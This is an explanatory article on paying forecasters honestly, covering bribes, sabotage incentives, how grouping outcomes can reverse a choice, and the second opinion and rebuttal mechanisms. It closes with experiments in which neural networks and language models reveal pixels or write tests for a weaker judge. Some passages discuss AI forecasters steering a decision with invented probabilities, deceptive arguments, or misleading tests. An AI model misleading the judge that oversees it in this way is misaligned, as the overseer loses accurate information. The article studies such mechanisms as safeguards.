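The protection depends heavily on the form of the bribe. The model allows only bribes proportional to total spending, which are expensive because the company also pays for spending that would have happened anyway. If the company could see the reports, it could pay an expert directly to report 80% instead of 30%. The expert would lose about $10,400 in expected pay, and the company would gain $125,000. Keeping the reports secret would prevent this, but the company could still offer a percentage of any spending above,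 say, $80 million, which would cost it much less than a percentage of the total. The protection would also weaken if the city spent almost nothing after low forecasts.

### Forecasters who can change the outcome

The mayor's forecaster can't affect the weather, but employees who forecast whether a product will ship on time may be able to delay it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, warn that a company's internal prediction market could encourage such sabotage, and that a market on terrorist attacks could encourage terrorism.

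The quadratic rule pays more for failure than for success after any report below 50%, so an employee who has reported a 30% chance of shipping on time can earn more by causing a delay. Shi and colleagues call a payment *principal-aligned* if it never gives forecasters a reason to make the outcome worse for the decision maker. With two outcomes, this means success must never pay less than failure. Othman and Sandholm's payment meets this condition, so its bonus removes the incentive for sabotage as well as the incentive to steer the decision.

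Protection against sabotage is expensive when there are many forecasters. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism may have to pay on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. For example, in the small market from the previous section, where the price in dollars equals the number of shares sold, a trader who sells shares until the price falls from 60 to 30 cents owes 0.3 shares and gains if the project fails. If each person trades only once, the company can remove this incentive to sabotage the project by giving everyone a free share. With 100 traders, the free shares could cost $100, whereas running the market alone could cost at most 12.5 cents. Boutilier similarly finds that when forecasters with private interests report in turn, the subsidy needed to keep them all taking part grows with their number.

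Wages may already provide some of this protection. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models traders who later help decide the outcome, such as a congressional staffer who bets on a vote. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) adds the costs and rewards such traders face outside the market. In its model, two employees trade on whether their project will succeed. In each round, both choose how hard to work and then report a forecast, and the project's chance of success depends on their total effort.

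If hard work brings a net reward or a net cost outside the market, both employees forecast honestly. They always work hard in the first case and always slack in the second, exactly as they would without a market. The outside cost has to be large enough compared with the market's stakes. For two equally influential employees, it must be more than an eighth of a point per round, on a scale where scores run from −1 to 1. When hard work carries neither a cost nor a reward, the employees may slack and may also bluff with false early forecasts.

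The result should reassure a manager only if the company already rewards effort. Otherwise the market correctly forecasts a failure that its own traders cause. Di and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes two risk-neutral employees who face the same kind of cost and learn from each other's reports in a simplified way, and they call for experiments. Their model also has no manager who acts on the price. An employee who expected a low forecast to bring in extra staff would have another reason to misreport, because the forecast would affect their workload as well as their trading profit.

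## Choosing which outcomes the forecasts should cover

A decision maker can choose the wrong action even when a forecaster with no stake in the decision reports honestly about every action. This happens when the forecasts combine outcomes that the decision maker values very differently. So far the decision maker has always chosen the list of outcomes. Hudson and colleagues study how to pay forecasters to choose it, since forecasters often know better which details matter.

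### How grouping outcomes can reverse a choice

In their example, a company must decide whether to keep its old software or deploy an update.

| Outcome | Utility | Chance with the old system | Chance with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The old system has an expected utility of 7.6 and the update has 7.45, so the company should keep the old system. But a realistic list might include hundreds of outcomes, and the company would want a shorter one. If a forecast gives only the total chance of a group of outcomes, the company in this example treats those outcomes as equally likely.

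| Outcomes in the forecast | Old system | Update | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.6 | 7.45 | old system |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.9 | 7.375 | old system |
| Success, failure | 7.4 | 7.75 | update |
| One outcome covering everything | 6 | 6 | old system (by default in a tie) |

The company can merge the two successes without harm, but if it also merges the two failures, it will wrongly deploy the update, even though every number it received was correct. The update succeeds slightly more often than the old system, 75% of the time compared with 70%. But a single figure for "failure" doesn't show that most of the update's failures are major, while most of the old system's are minor.

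*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg, 2017) explains that someone who maximises expected utility can safely group outcomes when they give each group the average utility of its members, weighted by how likely each member is. On that basis, a failure is worth about 4.2 with the old system and 1 with the update, but the company used 2.5 for both. To find the right values, the company would need the detail that the forecast left out.

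Adding detail can also make a choice worse. When a single outcome covers everything, the company keeps the old system by default, which is the right choice. Splitting that outcome into success and failure leads the company to make the wrong choice. On average, more information never hurts someone who draws the best conclusions from it. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that it can hurt a decision maker who follows some other fixed rule. The company's habit of splitting groups evenly is such a rule.

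### Two standards for a short description

People always simplify their decisions to some extent. As Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*, Leonard Savage distinguished the "grand world" problem, which includes everything that might matter to a choice, from the "small world" problems that people solve in practice. The philosopher James Joyce holds that using a small-world problem is rational to the extent that one is justified in believing the grand-world problem would have the same solution. The company has trouble meeting this condition because it hasn't seen the details it would need to check.

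Call a list of outcome groups a *description* if it covers every possibility exactly once. One description is finer than another if it only splits the other's groups. Hudson and colleagues give two standards that a short description might meet:

- A description is *settled* if no finer description would change the decision maker's choice.
- A description is *sufficient* if it leads to the choice that the decision maker would make with full detail.

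Every settled description is sufficient, because full detail is itself a finer description, but a description can be sufficient without being settled. In the software example, the single outcome is sufficient but not settled, because splitting it into success and failure changes the choice. The simplest settled description has three outcomes, such as success, minor failure and major failure.

A company that only wants to make the right choice with as little reading as possible should ask for the simplest sufficient description. But that description may contain almost no information, and here it leads to the right choice only because ties go to the old system. A company that wants to understand its choice, or to be sure that no further fact would reverse it, should ask for the simplest settled description.

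"Simplest" also needs a definition. If it means the fewest outcomes, a description that merges "exceeds target" with "major failure" and keeps the other two separate also qualifies as a simplest settled description, though few people would find the merged category useful. Hudson and colleagues allow an entropy-based measure as well, which favours descriptions that put most of the probability in a few groups. Merging the two successes is best by that measure.

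### Why one forecaster is not enough

Suppose the company pays a single forecaster for a description, and the payment can depend on the description, the forecasts, the action and the result. The company can't write down how it would react to every possible description, so the payment has to work however the company chooses its action.

Some companies would keep the old system whatever the forecast, and others would always deploy the update. For both, the best description is the single outcome, because no detail affects their decision. The payment must therefore be highest for a forecaster who reports the single outcome, whichever action the company takes.

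Now consider a company that keeps the old system if it gets no detail and deploys the update if it gets any. The company needs the detail, but a forecaster who gives it earns less than they would have earned for reporting the single outcome after the same action. If reporting the single outcome earns at least as much when the company keeps the old system as when it deploys the update, the forecaster does best to withhold the detail. If it earns more when the company deploys the update, the same argument applies with the two systems swapped. Hudson and colleagues conclude that no way of paying one forecaster can reliably elicit either kind of description.

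A company that can measure its own utility can avoid this problem by paying the forecaster a share of the result plus a small bonus for brevity. This works under the same condition as the small bonus for accuracy described earlier. Hudson and colleagues, though, have in mind decision makers who can't specify their utility, or who value being informed for its own sake.

In an older proposal, *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace (2014) suggests paying an informant a fee each time the listener changes their mind within a set period. Grace assumes the informant can withhold evidence but can't fake it. By the end of the period, the listener will hold the conclusion that all the evidence supports, because otherwise the informant could reveal the rest and collect another fee.

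This gives the informant no reason to be brief or direct. In the software example, the informant could first report only success and failure, leading the company to switch to the update, and then distinguish between the failures, leading it to switch back. The company would make the right choice, but only after needlessly changing its mind twice.

### Paying for a second opinion

A comment on the post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* sketches a version in which two parties take turns dividing the outcomes into clusters. The hope is that the first party will propose as few clusters as possible while ensuring that dividing them further wouldn't change the decision maker's mind. Hudson and colleagues turn this into a payment called the *second opinion mechanism*. They first assume that detailed forecasts already exist and that both forecasters know them, but that they would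 take the company a lot of effort to read.

Anna reports a description. Ben then either repeats it or splits some of its outcomes further. The company works out what it would choose under each version. Let S₁ and S₂ be the simplicity of Anna's and Ben's versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anna receives

2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if Ben's version changes the choice,

and Ben receives the same amount with the opposite sign. The payments again add up to zero, so the two have no reason to collude.

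Ben loses money if he adds detail that doesn't change the choice, because the extra detail lowers S₂. If his detail changes the choice, he gains 4, which is more than simplicity can be worth. He therefore changes the choice whenever he can, and otherwise repeats what Anna said. In the software example, let simplicity be 1 for one outcome, 2/3 for two, 1/3 for three and 0 for four.

| Anna's description | Ben's best reply | Anna's pay |
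|---|---|---|
| One outcome | splits it into success and failure | −2.67 |
| Success, failure | separates minor from major failures | −3 |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | repeats it | 0.33 |
| All four | repeats it | 0 |

Anna does best with three outcomes, the fewest that leave Ben no way to gain an advantage. Hudson and colleagues prove that in equilibrium, for any finite list of outcomes, Anna reports a simplest settled description and Ben repeats it.

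A single forecaster couldn't be trusted in this role because the company couldn't tell whether a missing detail mattered. Here Ben looks for a missing detail that matters to the company, which can check whether he has found one by seeing whether its choice changes.

### Adding a rebuttal

If the company wants the simplest sufficient description, Ben's right to object is too strong. He can overturn a correct choice with a detail that is true but misleading on its own. The *rebuttal mechanism* therefore gives Anna a final turn, in which she may split Ben's version further. With S₃ for the simplicity of the final version, she receives

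4S₁ − 2S₂ + S₃,

plus 4 if Ben changed the choice and she changed it back, or minus 8 if the final choice differs from the one her first description led to. Ben again receives the opposite.

Suppose the company now deploys the update when the two options tie, so reporting the single outcome leads to the wrong choice. Anna can instead report just two outcomes, "major failure" and "anything else". The expected utilities are then 7.6 for the old system and 6.4 for the update, so the company keeps the old system.

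Ben can separate out the outcome "exceeds target", which is much more likely with the update. The figures then become 6.8 and 6.95, and the company switches to the update. Anna can respond by separating "meets target" from "minor failure", which restores full detail, and the company switches back. Ben would lose 6 by starting this exchange but only 2 by repeating Anna's description, so he repeats it. If her first description had led to the wrong choice, he could have replied with enough detail to correct the choice permanently, and she would have lost.

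In equilibrium, nobody adds anything to Anna's first description, and no sufficient description is simpler. The company gets a shorter report than it would with a second opinion alone, but it has to trust that Anna could have answered any objection Ben might have raised.

### Asking for the forecasts as well

Often no detailed forecast exists, because the full list of outcomes is too long or even infinite. The forecasters then have to supply probabilities along with the description. Hudson and colleagues combine the second opinion mechanism with Hudson's joint scoring rule, which pays each forecaster for being more accurate than the other:

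1. Anna reports a description and, for each action, the probability of every outcome in it.
2. Ben either gives his own probabilities for the same outcomes, or proposes a finer description and gives probabilities for that.
3. If Ben has proposed a finer description, Anna gives her probabilities for it too.
4. The company takes the action with the most favourable forecast from either of them and observes the result.

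Each forecaster is paid partly for the description and partly for accuracy. Ben might invent probabilities to change the choice and collect the 4. To discourage this, when the two sets of probabilities lead to different choices, the company multiplies the accuracy part by a number large enough that lying costs a forecaster more on average than he could gain by changing the choice.

In equilibrium, Anna reports a simplest settled description, Ben adds only his probabilities, and both are honest about the action taken. As with Hudson's original rule, they gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but may also lose nothing. The proof requires that further detail eventually stops changing the choice. It also doesn't allow simplicity to be measured by entropy, because a forecaster could then improve its score by misreporting the probabilities for actions not taken.

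The multiplier can be very large. Suppose there are two outcomes, and Anna and Ben report chances of 50% and 51% for one of them under the action taken, a difference large enough to lead to different choices. Under the quadratic rule, the multiplier would be 80,000, and one forecaster would lose nearly 800 points to the other, even though changing the choice is worth only 4 points. Forecasters who agree exactly avoid such transfers, but real forecasters seldom agree exactly.

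### What the two forecasters and the decision maker must know

All these results assume that Anna and Ben have the same beliefs. If Ben knows about a software fault that Anna has never heard of, she can't account for it in her description. He will probably raise it, which helps the company, but the proofs no longer guarantee that the result is settled or as short as possible. If the forecasters also supply the probabilities and their beliefs differ, they again have an incentive to steer the decision, a problem that affects all joint scoring.

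Both forecasters must also know how the decision maker will choose given any description, including ones that nobody reports. If a company reacts unpredictably, Anna cannot tell when she has said enough.

The decision maker must understand an outcome once someone points it out. If the company doesn't realise that "the update corrupts the backup files" is a disaster, separating that outcome from other faults won't change its choice, so neither forecaster gains by mentioning it. Hudson and colleagues consider it safer to restrict the forecasters to dividing up outcomes than to let them argue freely, because this leaves less room for deceptive arguments. But the payments are designed only to lead the decision maker to the choice it would make with full detail, even if that choice is poor.

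The method saves little effort at first, since the decision maker has to judge several descriptions to decide whom to pay. It saves more later if the forecasters are AI systems trained with these payments. Once a system has learned to give a good description, the decision maker can ask it once and skip the second opinion. Hudson and colleagues designed a training version in which one model plays every role in turn and sees only the previous description.

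### Revealing just enough of a picture

Their first experiment tested this version on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One neural network, the judge, learned to recognise digits from partly hidden images. A second network saw the whole image and chose which of its 784 pixels to reveal to the judge. Revealing more pixels corresponds to a finer description. They counted the judge's answer as changed if at least 25 percentage points of probability moved from some digits to others.

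After training, the second network revealed an average of 34.9 pixels, less than 5% of the image, and the judge identified the digit correctly 98.6% of the time. In a harder version, the network had to reveal the same pixel positions in two different images. It then revealed 54.3 pixels, with the same accuracy for each digit.

These descriptions were mostly sufficient, but most were not settled. Hudson and colleagues tested them by adding up to 32 more pixels, each chosen to change the judge's answer as much as possible. Only 40.7% of the single-digit selections gave the same answer as the full image and kept it when pixels were added. For pairs of images, the figure was 17.9%.

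The reward was meant to produce descriptions that further details would not overturn, but a second opinion protects only against details that the second forecaster finds. During training, the second opinions were four replies sampled from the same network, and these evidently missed many of the pixels that a deliberate search found. Sampling eight replies and penalising the network if any of them changed the judge's answer raised the single-digit figure to 55.5%. Counting much smaller shifts in the judge's answer as changes during training raised it to 90.6%, but the network then revealed 71.5 pixels.

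The judge's weaknesses also mattered. In a version with smaller images, 77.5% of the selections held up against a different search for pixels that would overturn them, compared with only 33.5% when the judge had not been trained on misleading pixels.

### Choosing tests for a weaker judge

The second experiment is closer to practical use. A language model saw a short programming problem and two attempted solutions, and wrote tests to show which was better. A weaker model then chose between the solutions. Each test splits the possible programs into those that pass and those that fail, so adding a test gives a finer description.

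Hudson and colleagues first tried this without any training. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 twelve different prompts and used Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, which saw the test results but not the solutions. Both solutions in each pair had faults, because if one were correct, a single test that the other failed would be enough to decide between them. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. The most insistent requests for brevity cut this to just under two, but the judge then chose correctly less often.

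Prompts that described the second opinion or rebuttal game did better than the ordinary prompts on both counts. With a prompt that explained the rebuttal payments, Claude wrote 2.5 tests on average and the judge was right 86% of the time. But nobody played the later rounds, so no second forecaster checked the tests. The result shows that describing the game is a good way to ask for relevant tests, but Hudson and colleagues accept that a well-written ordinary prompt might do as well.

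They then trained eight smaller models with the second opinion payments. Each model was judged by a copy of itself that could see the solutions and answered without reasoning first. The table shows results on 33 problems the models had not seen in training. Accuracy covers only pairs in which one solution was clearly better.

| Model | Tests before training | Tests after | Judge correct before | Judge correct after |
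|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

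Five models learned to write significantly fewer tests. Hudson and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard for the smallest model to learn, and that the largest had little to gain because very capable models can already do the task when prompted.

They describe accuracy as close to flat, since only Nemotron 3 Nano's decline was statistically significant. But accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, by 1 to 8.7 percentage points, so the shorter lists probably left out some tests that mattered. The figures also exclude a few comparisons in which the first set of tests moved the judge away from the correct answer. The payments reward such a move when the previous tests were open to challenge, on the assumption that a later turn will correct it.
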